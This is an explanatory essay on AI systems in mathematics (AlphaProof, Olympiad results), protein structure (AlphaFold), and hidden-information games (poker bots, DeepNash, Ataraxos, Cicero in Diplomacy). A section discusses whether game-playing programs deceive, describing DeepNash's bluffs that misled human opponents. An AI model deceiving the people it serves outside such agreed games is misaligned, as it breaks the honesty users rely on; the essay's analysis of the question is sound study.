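Trinh and colleagues put AlphaGeometry close to the average Olympiad gold medallist, but the comparison is rough. They gave contestants partial credit, counting 4 points out of 7 as 0.57 of a problem, while the program scored either 1 or 0. They also left out about a quarter of the geometry problems because these did not fit the program's input language. Contestants read the problems in ordinary language and also face algebra, number theory and combinatorics in the same contest.

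### How AlphaProof learns to prove theorems

AlphaProof works on those other subjects and writes its proofs in the formal language Lean. A Lean user proves a theorem by entering commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. For example, one tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q. Lean accepts the finished proof only if every step is valid.

At each point in a proof, AlphaProof's neural network suggests some tactics and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and spends most of its time on the branches that look shortest. As *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains, the system receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits into parts, its value *G* is that of the hardest part:

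*G* = min(*G*<sub>1</sub>, *G*<sub>2</sub>, …)

If one part needs 3 more tactics and another needs 8, the value is −8 rather than −11. This encourages AlphaProof to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

DeepMind trained AlphaProof's network first on code and mathematical text and then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Most of the learning came afterwards, from practice. A version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. Mistranslations did little harm because they still gave the system something to prove or disprove. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the training procedure adjusted the network to make similar steps more likely.

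AlphaProof's method comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go through self-play, improving by playing against copies of itself. Proving a theorem involves no opponent and no standard starting position, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems to train on instead of games.

For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can also generate simpler or more general versions and train on those before returning to the original. This helps, but it takes far more computation. On past Olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 58.3% with an average of 500 chip-days per problem, or 360,000 times as much computation. With the larger amount, it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

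### From silver medal to full marks

Each of the six Olympiad problems is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. About half of the contestants get a medal, and the score needed for gold depends on how hard the problems are. The thresholds below come from the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* and the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

| Year | System | Points | Gold threshold | Time | How the system received the problems |
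|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Up to three days per problem | In formal language, after translation by experts |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | 4.5 hours per session | In ordinary language |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 35 | 4.5 hours per session | In ordinary language |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 | A limit set for AI entrants | From the organisers, after the human contestants had finished |

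In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 fully solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored no points on the other two, both in combinatorics. According to DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving a formal translation of it. AlphaProof took two to three days for each of the other three, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved.

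DeepMind also used a general model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to help AlphaProof. Some Olympiad problems require an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions that satisfy an equation. For these, Gemini produced hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and tried to prove the remaining candidates.

The leading results in 2025 came from general models. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe a language model that read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The Olympiad's coordinators gave it full marks on five of the six problems, for a total of 35 points. OpenAI also reported 35 points, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that the company evaluated its own model on the problems without entering the contest.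 *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's statement that the model had no tools or internet access.

The two models were not equally general. Deep Think was a general model, but Google had prepared it for the contest with further training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. OpenAI claimed to have used only general-purpose techniques. The Olympiad's coordinators vouched for Google's answers but did not examine the system that produced them, so no outsider had confirmed either company's account of its methods.

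The models of 2025 ranked only slightly higher among the contestants than the systems of 2024. The 2024 score of 28 was one point short of the top 58 of 609 contestants (9.5%), and the 2025 score of 35 was just enough to join the top 72 of 630 (11.4%). The more important changes were that the models no longer needed experts to translate the problems and finished in hours instead of days.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that even the gold medal was no great surprise. The problems that Deep Think solved were rated between 5 and 25 on a scale of Olympiad difficulty, and earlier that year it had solved one rated 30 from the American national Olympiad. But most people could not yet use a model with that ability. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contests to avoid contamination, found that the models it evaluated scored below 40% on the same IMO. The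 best of them outperformed the top 1% of human participants across its contests, so their weakness was specifically in writing proofs.

A year later, AI systems reached the maximum score. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three related models from the Chinese social media company RedNote, earned all 42 points. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei also announced full marks for its Celia system. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores too. RedNote said that the rules forbade human intervention during the test and that the organisers graded the submissions. The best AI systems equalled the best contestants under 20, and the contest no longer separates systems that strong.

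Unofficial tests suggest that many other models were close behind, though the details are less reliable. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported a perfect 42 points for all four. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports 42 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but only 35 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had a perfect score in Das's test. Cline lists each model's best score, so a typical attempt may have earned less.

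In 2026 a contestant could win gold without completely solving any of the hard problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest model to reach gold in Cline's test, scored 30 points, one more than gold required, for about 12 cents. It got full marks on problems 1, 4 and 5 and only partial credit on the other three. People found the same three problems hard. The six members of the British team earned 125 of the 126 available points on problems 1, 4 and 5, but 38 of 126 on the rest. By contrast, DeepMind's systems missed gold in 2024 even though they solved that year's hardest problem.

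### Research mathematics in 2026

The AlphaProof paper, published in November 2025, described research mathematics as a considerable further step because Olympiad problems have known solutions and use a fixed stock of concepts. AI systems took that step within months. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's Fable then helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

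In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days, supervised by one researcher. Mathematicians had proved the theorem decades earlier, but nobody had settled the Erdős or Jacobian conjectures, so the models had no solution to those in their training data to repeat.

### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

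AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories determine by experiment. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in 2021, laboratories had determined the shapes of about 100,000 distinct proteins, while biologists knew billions of sequences.

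A protein has too many possible shapes to try them all. Even if each of 100 links in a chain could take just three positions, the chain would have 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes. AlphaFold 2 instead gets much of its information from evolution, by searching databases for related proteins, often from other species, and lining up their sequences. If a positively charged amino acid at position 20 sits against a negatively charged one at position 85, a mutation that reverses the first charge may make the protein unstable unless the second charge reverses too. Positions that tend to change together across many related proteins are therefore probably close in space, even when they are far apart along the chain.

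The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions. It updates both tables repeatedly using attention, a technique that weighs each piece of information by its relevance to the part being updated. Some of the updates consider three positions at once, because the distances between them must be consistent:

*d*(A, C) ≤ *d*(A, B) + *d*(B, C)

If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can be at most 10 ångströms apart. The last part of the network turns the tables into coordinates by moving and rotating each amino acid as a small rigid piece. AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it, and gives a confidence score for each amino acid.

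The main test was CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years. Its organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published, so no entrant can have trained on the answers. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångström, against 2.8 for the runner-up. To calculate the error for a protein, one lays the predicted chain over the measured one, takes the distance *d* between each pair of corresponding points, and computes

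error = √[(*d*<sub>1</sub>² + *d*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *d*<sub>*N*</sub>²) / *N*]

The CASP14 figures measure errors in the chain's backbone, using the 95% of the chain that fits best so that a few poorly fitting parts do not dominate the result. When the amino acids' side groups are included, Jumper and colleagues report errors of 1.5 ångström for AlphaFold and 3.5 for the best alternative. For many proteins, AlphaFold's prediction was about as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

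Proteins function mainly by binding to other molecules, but AlphaFold 2 mostly left those molecules out. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the method to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible arrangement. On a set of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, it placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position about 76% of the time. In October 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins by computer.

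### Where AlphaFold is weak

AlphaFold 2 became much less accurate when it could find fewer than about 30 related sequences. AlphaFold 3 can also be wrong about proteins that have no single correct shape. It sometimes predicts an ordered structure for disordered proteins, which are loose and flexible. Other proteins change shape when they bind to another molecule. Abramson and colleagues describe a family of enzymes that are open until they bind, but AlphaFold 3 always predicted them as closed.

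In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) studied proteins that switch between two folds. They generated more than 280,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold and found both folds for 35% of the switching proteins that were probably in its training data. AlphaFold predicted the switch for one of seven such proteins outside the training data.

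Unfamiliar binding partners cause a similar problem. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs on 2,600 combinations of a protein and a small molecule that laboratories published after the programs' training cutoff. Accuracy fell steadily as the combinations became less like those in the training data. A high average score on newly published structures can hide this weakness, because many new structures closely resemble old ones.

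Later contests broadly confirmed the 2020 result for single proteins. At CASP16 in 2024, at least one group predicted the correct overall fold for every protein domain (a part of a protein that folds as a unit). Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who assessed those entries in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, still found errors where binding to another molecule changes a protein's shape.

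### Checkable targets and opponents who adapt

The Olympiad systems and AlphaFold both worked on problems whose answers people could check. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and laboratory measurements show how far a predicted atom is from its true position. Such checks let a system train on a huge number of examples without a person judging each attempt, which is why AlphaProof could practise on 80 million statements. AlphaFold had far fewer known structures to learn from, but each one gave the positions of thousands of atoms.

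An automatic check also makes failed attempts cheap. If each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A system that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 99.3% chance of finding a proof within 500 attempts, and Lean can check which one works. A union negotiator cannot make 500 offers and keep the best, because the employer hears the bad offers too, and each one affects how it responds to the next.

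The negotiator also faces an employer who adapts, whereas theorems and protein structures do not change in response to attempts to prove or predict them. In a negotiation, the best offer depends on what the other side expects, and making an offer changes those expectations. A tactic that once worked may fail when the other side learns to recognise it. The Olympiad and CASP scores do not measure how well a system copes with an opponent who adapts, so even high scores cannot establish human-level strategic skill.

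Machines can also solve problems in which an opponent adapts. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go with a method later used in AlphaProof. In those games the rules determine the winner, and a copy of the program can stand in for the opponent. Strategy among people often lacks both advantages. It may take years to find out whether an agreement was good, and a copy of a program may be a poor substitute for a person who holds a grudge or distrusts machines. These are reasons to expect slower progress at bargaining than at mathematics, but they are not evidence that current models bargain badly.

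Those who expect faster progress reply that reasoning learned on problems with checkable answers carries over to other tasks. The Olympiad results give this some support. Lean cannot directly check a proof written in ordinary language, and the models *MathArena* tested in 2025 were much better at contests with a single final answer than at writing proofs. By 2026, several models could write complete proofs that experts accepted. OpenAI's 2025 result is another example if the company did use only general-purpose techniques for its model.

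However, writing proofs is similar to calculating answers, and developers can also train models on proofs directly, as Google did with Deep Think. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to less similar tasks. They compared more than 20 reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and other tasks, and found that most of the models that had improved at mathematics improved little on the other tasks.

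They then trained versions of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. The model often got worse at other tasks when it learned by imitating worked solutions, but its gains carried over well when it learned by trying problems and receiving a reward for correct answers. Leading developers now rely heavily on such rewards, so the second result is more relevant to current models, and it makes some benefit to strategic tasks plausible. For example, a model that reasons better should be better at working out what an offer is worth to each side. But the experiment did not include an opponent with goals of its own, and METR's tests in 2026 still found models weaker at work that required judgement than at work a computer could score.

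## How does a program learn to bluff?

Bluffing well doesn't always require insight into other people, even though a bet on a weak hand works only if the opponent takes it seriously. In a small enough game, school algebra gives the right amount of bluffing. Programs that approximate the same kind of answer for much larger games have beaten leading human players at poker and the board game Stratego.

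Two-player poker is a *zero-sum game*, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It also has *hidden information*, because neither player can see the other's cards. In chess, where both players see everything, a best move is still best if the opponent knows it is coming. A poker player who always does the same thing with the same cards lets the opponent infer them, and therefore needs a *mixed strategy*, which chooses actions at random with set probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the best mixed strategy is to play each option a third of the time. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form an *equilibrium*.

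### Poker with three cards

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, a 1950 paper by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, reduces poker to two players and three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts an ante of one chip in the pot and draws a card. The first player passes or bets one more chip. After a pass, the second player has the same choice. Whoever faces a bet must call, by adding a chip, or fold and lose the ante. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other player after two passes, or two chips after a called bet.

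Most of the decisions are easy. A player should never call with a 1, which cannot win, or fold a 3, which cannot lose. After a pass, the second player should always bet with a 3. Neither player should bet with a 2, because an opponent with a 1 will fold and an opponent with a 3 will call.

The second player still has to decide how often to bluff by betting with a 1 after a pass, and how often to call a bet with a 2. Let these probabilities be *b* and *c*.

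To find *b*, suppose that the first player has passed with a 2 and now faces a bet. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips from a 1 and loses 2 to a 3. The second player bets every 3 but only a fraction *b* of the 1s, so calling earns (2*b* − 2)/(*b* + 1) on average. If the second player bluffs too rarely, the first player can profit by always folding, and if the second player bluffs too often, by always calling. The second player prevents both by making the two choices equally good:

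(2*b* − 2)/(*b* + 1) = −1, so *b* = 1/3

To find *c*, suppose that the first player holds a 1. Passing always loses 1 chip. A bluff loses 2 chips to a 3. Against a 2, it loses 2 chips if the second player calls and wins 1 if the second player folds. Passing and bluffing are equally good when

½(−2) + ½[(1 − *c*) − 2*c*] = −1, so *c* = 1/3

The first player has more freedom. Let *v* be the probability of betting a 3 at once instead of passing in the hope that the second player will bet. Let *x* be the probability of bluffing with a 1, and *y* that of calling with a 2 after a pass. When the second player holds a 2 and faces a bet, calling and folding are equally good if

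(2*x* − 2*v*)/(*x* + *v*) = −1, so *x* = *v*/3

When the second player holds a 1 after a pass, passing loses 1 chip. Bluffing wins 1 chip from a 2 that folds, but loses 2 chips to a 2 that calls or to a 3 that the first player chose not to bet. These are equally good if

[(1 − *y*) − 2*y* − 2(1 − *v*)]/(2 − *v*) = −1, so *y* = (1 + *v*)/3

Any value of *v* from 0 to 1 gives an equilibrium. A first player who bets every 3 should bluff with a third of the 1s and call with two thirds of the 2s. A first player who never opens with a bet should call with a third of the 2s.

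The table shows what the first player earns on average against a second player who bluffs and calls a third of the time.

| First player's card | Passing first | Betting first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| 3 | +7/6 | +7/6 |

Each card is equally likely, so the best possible average is

⅓(−1 − ⅓ + 7/6) = −1/18

The first player can also guarantee an average loss of no more than this. If the first player uses the strategy with *v* = 0, the second player's best average results are −1 with a 1, 0 with a 2 and +7/6 with a 3, which average to a gain of 1/18. Kuhn suggests that the first player is at a disadvantage because they have to act first.

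The second player has to bluff. An opponent who knew that the second player never bluffed would fold a 2 whenever the second player bet, and could turn the second player's average gain of 1/18 into a loss of at least 1/18. How much to bluff also depends on the stakes. Kuhn found that when the bet is twice the ante, the first player should never bluff and the second player doesn't need to. *Sandbagging in One-Card Poker* (Miao, 2014) added the option of raising a bet and found that the average result stayed at 1/18.

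### How self-play finds an equilibrium

The two-player version of no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, far too many to solve in this way. Noam Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe Libratus, which approximates an equilibrium through self-play. The program starts by playing at random against a copy of itself. After each hand, it works out what the other available actions would have earned, and keeps a running total for each action *a*, called its regret:

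*R*(*a*) = Σ [*v*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*) − *v*<sub>*t*</sub>]

Here *v*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*) is what the action would have earned in round *t*, and *v*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the program's actual mix of actions earns on average. The program then chooses actions with higher regret more often.

In Kuhn's game, suppose one copy rarely calls with a 2. The other copy earns more by bluffing, so it bluffs more. Calling then becomes profitable, so the first copy calls more. This makes bluffing unprofitable again. The probabilities may keep swinging, but their averages approach an equilibrium.

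The reason is that the game is zero-sum. Suppose that the first player has won an average of *u* chips per hand, and that no fixed strategy would have improved either player's average by more than a small amount *ε*. The second player has won an average of −*u*, and no strategy could have won more than −*u* + *ε* against the first player's average strategy. The first player's average strategy therefore guarantees at least *u* − *ε*. By the same argument, the second player's average strategy limits the first player to at most *u* + *ε*. As training continues, *ε* shrinks towards zero, and so does the amount either player could gain by changing strategy.

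This argument fails if one player's winnings are not exactly the other's losses. With more than two players, there is a further problem because even if each player finds an equilibrium, their combined choices may not form one. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* gives the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player picks a different one, their points will probably not be evenly spaced.

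The same difficulty arises when players share interests. Drivers are safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but a program that learned to keep left by driving with copies of itself would be dangerous on a road where people keep right. Bakhtin and colleagues dealt with this in Diplomacy by adjusting Cicero's self-play towards human behaviour.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus's weaker predecessor, Claudico, lost to four leading professionals in 2015. Communications of the ACM reports that its developers then scrapped it and started again. Libratus first used self-play on a simplified version of the game that treated similar hands and bets as identical. During a match, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of each hand. Overnight, it calculated responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

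In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory opening bet, and finished ahead of each opponent. The professionals had a reason to play well, because they split a $200,000 prize pool partly according to their results.

Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents' weaknesses, because a program that departs from equilibrium to do so becomes exploitable itself. Programs without a strategy close to equilibrium can be vulnerable too. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the AI systems that had defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2. They suggest this may be because the systems' training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium.

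Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, plays six-player poker, where self-play has no such guarantee either. When it searches for its next move, it calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding before it acts on its actual cards. If it bet only with the best hand, its opponents would learn to fold. Betting with some weak hands as well makes its bets harder to read. Carnegie Mellon University released a video of one very large bluff that worked against professionals.

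Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five drawn from 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. It won 0.048 big blinds per hand after a statistical correction for luck, with a standard error of 0.025. Facebook AI, which helped develop the program, calculated that this would be about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. In a second experiment, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.015.

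These results are less certain than Libratus's because the matches were much shorter. In the second experiment, Pluribus's lead over one of the two professionals, Chris Ferguson, was small enough to have been luck. Still, the two experiments are good evidence that self-play can produce a strong strategy even without a theoretical guarantee. They are weaker evidence about games that reward cooperation, because poker's rules forbid alliances.

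### DeepNash and the Stratego players

In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces on a board so that the opponent cannot see what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranked piece usually leaves the board. Each player tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways for a player to arrange the pieces, whereas a Texas hold'em player has only 1,326 possible starting hands. Methods that consider every possible hand in poker therefore do not work in Stratego.

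Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DeepNash, a program from DeepMind that learned the game from self-play alone. It does not search ahead during a game. Its training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, deals with the swings of ordinary self-play by changing the reward to

*r* − *k* log(*p*/*p*<sub>ref</sub>) + *k* log(*q*/*q*<sub>ref</sub>)

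Here *r* is the game's own reward, *p* is the probability the program gave its chosen action, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a reference strategy. *q* and *q*<sub>ref</sub> are the same probabilities for the opponent, and *k* sets the size of the adjustment. A player loses reward for choosing an action much more often than the reference strategy would, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. Training on this adjusted game settles on one strategy for each player instead of swinging between several. Those strategies become the new reference, and the process repeats.

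This procedure provably reaches an equilibrium in simple games. Nobody can compute how far DeepNash is from an equilibrium in Stratego, so the evidence comes from its game results. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, placing third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings.

Perolat and colleagues describe three of DeepNash's bluffs from these games. In the first, DeepNash used a Scout, a weak piece, to chase an enemy 8 as if the Scout were a 10, the highest rank. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that made it look weak, and the opponent lost an 8 by attacking it. In the third, DeepNash moved a Scout towards the enemy 10 as if the Scout were a Spy, which helped DeepNash capture a 5 a few moves later.

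DeepNash's ranking on Gravon exaggerates how well it compared with the best human players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most strong players had already left the site, and only 25 people appear in its final 2022 ranking. DeepNash's opponents there also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses specific to programs. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including most of its games against the highest-ranked players it faced.

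Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, is much stronger. It also learns through self-play, making large changes to its strategy early in training and smaller ones later. A second network estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses these estimates to generate possible positions, plays out its candidate moves from them, and shifts its strategy towards the moves that do best.

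Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player ever. Niemeijer earned extra money for wins and draws, had three weeks to play, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. In demonstration games at the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 and lost 2. It also won all four 50-game series against three leading players of Barrage, a version of Stratego with 8 pieces per side that calls for more bluffing.

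Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, based partly on a DeepNash researcher's recollection of how long it took. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

Sokota and colleagues also applied their methods to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In two-player games, Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of 25, but its partner was always another copy of the program. The score therefore does not measure how well Ataraxos would cooperate with people, who may give and interpret hints differently.

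Self-play has since also worked in Generals.io, a faster, real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Is bluffing deception?

Perolat and colleagues use the words "bluffing" and "deception" for convenience, because a human observer might describe DeepNash's moves that way. DeepNash was trained only to find an equilibrium and has no explicit model of its opponent. Ataraxos estimates which pieces the opponent has, but has no separate model of what the opponent believes. Anyone who thinks deception requires an intention to create a false belief can therefore reasonably deny that either program deceives.

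If deception requires no such intention, DeepNash's use of the Scout is a clear case of it. The opponent apparently took the Scout for a 10 and lost the Spy as a result.

Kuhn's game is a less clear case, because bluffing works even against an opponent who knows the exact strategy. When the first player holds a 2, the second player is equally likely to hold a 1 or a 3. If the first player passes and the second player bets, the probability of a 3 rises to 75%, because one such bet in four is a bluff. A first player who knows this has the odds right, but when the second player holds a 1, the bet has still made a 3 seem more likely. The bluff misleads the first player about that hand, but not about how the second player plays.

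The rules of both poker and Stratego also invite bluffing, and DeepMind (2022) calls Stratego "a game of bluff and tactics". This is a good reason not to blame a player who bluffs, but bluffing may still be deception, since a magician still fools an audience that has agreed to be fooled. Bluffing in these games doesn't betray trust, because neither player has any reason to rely on what the other's bets or moves seem to show. Diplomacy players do have reasons to rely on one another, because they make promises and need allies to win.

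## How did Cicero negotiate in Diplomacy, and how well did it play?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, starting in 1901. Meta AI describes it as a combination of Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*. Diplomacy has no dice or cards, and a player can rarely get far without help from a rival, so players spend much of the game privately negotiating who will help whom. Meta's Cicero was the first program to reach what its developers called human-level performance in the full game, including the negotiation.

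### The rules of Diplomacy

Each player controls one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A power starts with three or four centres and an army or fleet for each. Every winter, a power that has gained centres may build more units, and one that has lost centres must disband some. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright.

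Before each spring and autumn turn, the players talk in pairs. They can discuss anything, but no agreement is binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, so a player who relied on a promise can't change their orders after learning whether the other side kept it.

An order tells a unit to hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit. Support makes allies necessary. If an army in Paris attacks a lone army in Burgundy, the two are equally strong and nothing happens. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) gives the example of an army in Marseille supporting the move from Paris to Burgundy. The attack then outnumbers the defender two to one and drives it out. The supporting unit may belong to another player, but its order must name the exact move, and the support fails if somebody attacks the supporting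 unit.

Most games end in a draw or at an agreed date. A common scoring system then divides the points according to the square of each player's number of centres, *C*:

score of player *i* = *C*<sub>*i*</sub>² / (*C*<sub>1</sub>² + *C*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *C*<sub>7</sub>²)

If five surviving players hold 12, 8, 6, 5 and 3 centres, the leader scores 144/278, or 52%, and the weakest survivor scores 3%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. The scores always add up to 100%, but two players can both gain at the expense of a third, which is impossible in two-player poker.

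### Why self-play failed with people

Researchers began with no-press Diplomacy, a version without messages. Players can still communicate through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit to suggest an alliance. Some websites accept impossible orders, which players use as signals. Paquette and colleagues describe how Russia could suggest that France attack England by ordering a distant army to support an English move from Paris to London.

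The program DipNet learned mainly by imitating players in more than 150,000 human games, and it beat the earlier hand-written programs. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) added planning in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. Their program, SearchBot, used an imitation model to guess which orders each player might give, then looked for an equilibrium among those orders with a regret method like the one used in poker. In 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy, its average score was 26.6%, and it ranked 17th of 901 players.

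Both programs needed human games to learn from. DORA, the program in Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues' *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), learned entirely through self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, a single DORA among six copies of SearchBot averaged only 11.0%, less than an even share. But DORA had learned to play very well with copies of itself, and a single SearchBot among six DORAs averaged only 1.1%.

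The support rule explains this. Suppose England and France want to take Belgium from Germany. England can move in with French support, or France can move in with English support. Either plan works if both players follow it. If both move, they block each other, and if both give support, nobody moves. The choice between the plans is a convention, like which side of the road to drive on, and self-play may settle on one that people do not use. Two versions of DORA that had trained separately also could not cooperate with each other. One copy of either version, playing with six copies of the other, scored between 3% and 8%.

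*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested DORA against people. Each of the 200 games had one program and six human players, drawn from 62 participants. DORA's average score was 13%, which ranked it 32nd of the 43 participants, human or program, that played at least five games. Three expert players reviewed its games without knowing which program they were judging. They criticised it for starting needless fights and failing to work with its neighbours, and one wrote that it did not seem to "account for vindictiveness".

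The same tournament included two versions of a new program, Diplodocus, which also learned through self-play but lost reward for straying too far from human play. One version came first and the other third. The winner's average score was 27%, but the margin of error was too wide to show that it was better than the best human players. Cicero uses the same approach and also talks with the other players.

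Bakhtin and colleagues describe DeepMind's program for no-press Diplomacy as stronger than pure imitation but weaker than programs that search ahead. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a forum post from the day of Cicero's launch, therefore overstates the result when it says DeepMind solved the no-press game in 2020.

### How Cicero learned to write messages

The *intent* links Cicero's language model to the planner that chooses its moves. It is a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to.

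Cicero's 2.7-billion-parameter language model was first trained on internet text. Bakhtin and colleagues then obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included conversations, with 12,901,662 messages in all. They trained the model to predict each message from the conversation so far, the board, recent orders and the sender's skill rating from 1 to 5. During play, they always set the rating to 5 so that the model would imitate stronger players.

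A model trained only in this way would write plausible messages that had little to do with the planner's moves. The team therefore wanted to show it the intent behind every message in the training data, but players had not recorded their intents. The orders they submitted are an unreliable substitute, because a player may lie or change plans later in the conversation.

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team dealt with both problems. They trained a separate model to predict players' orders from their conversations. To keep lies out of its training data, they estimated for each turn how likely someone was to complain soon with a message such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest estimates.

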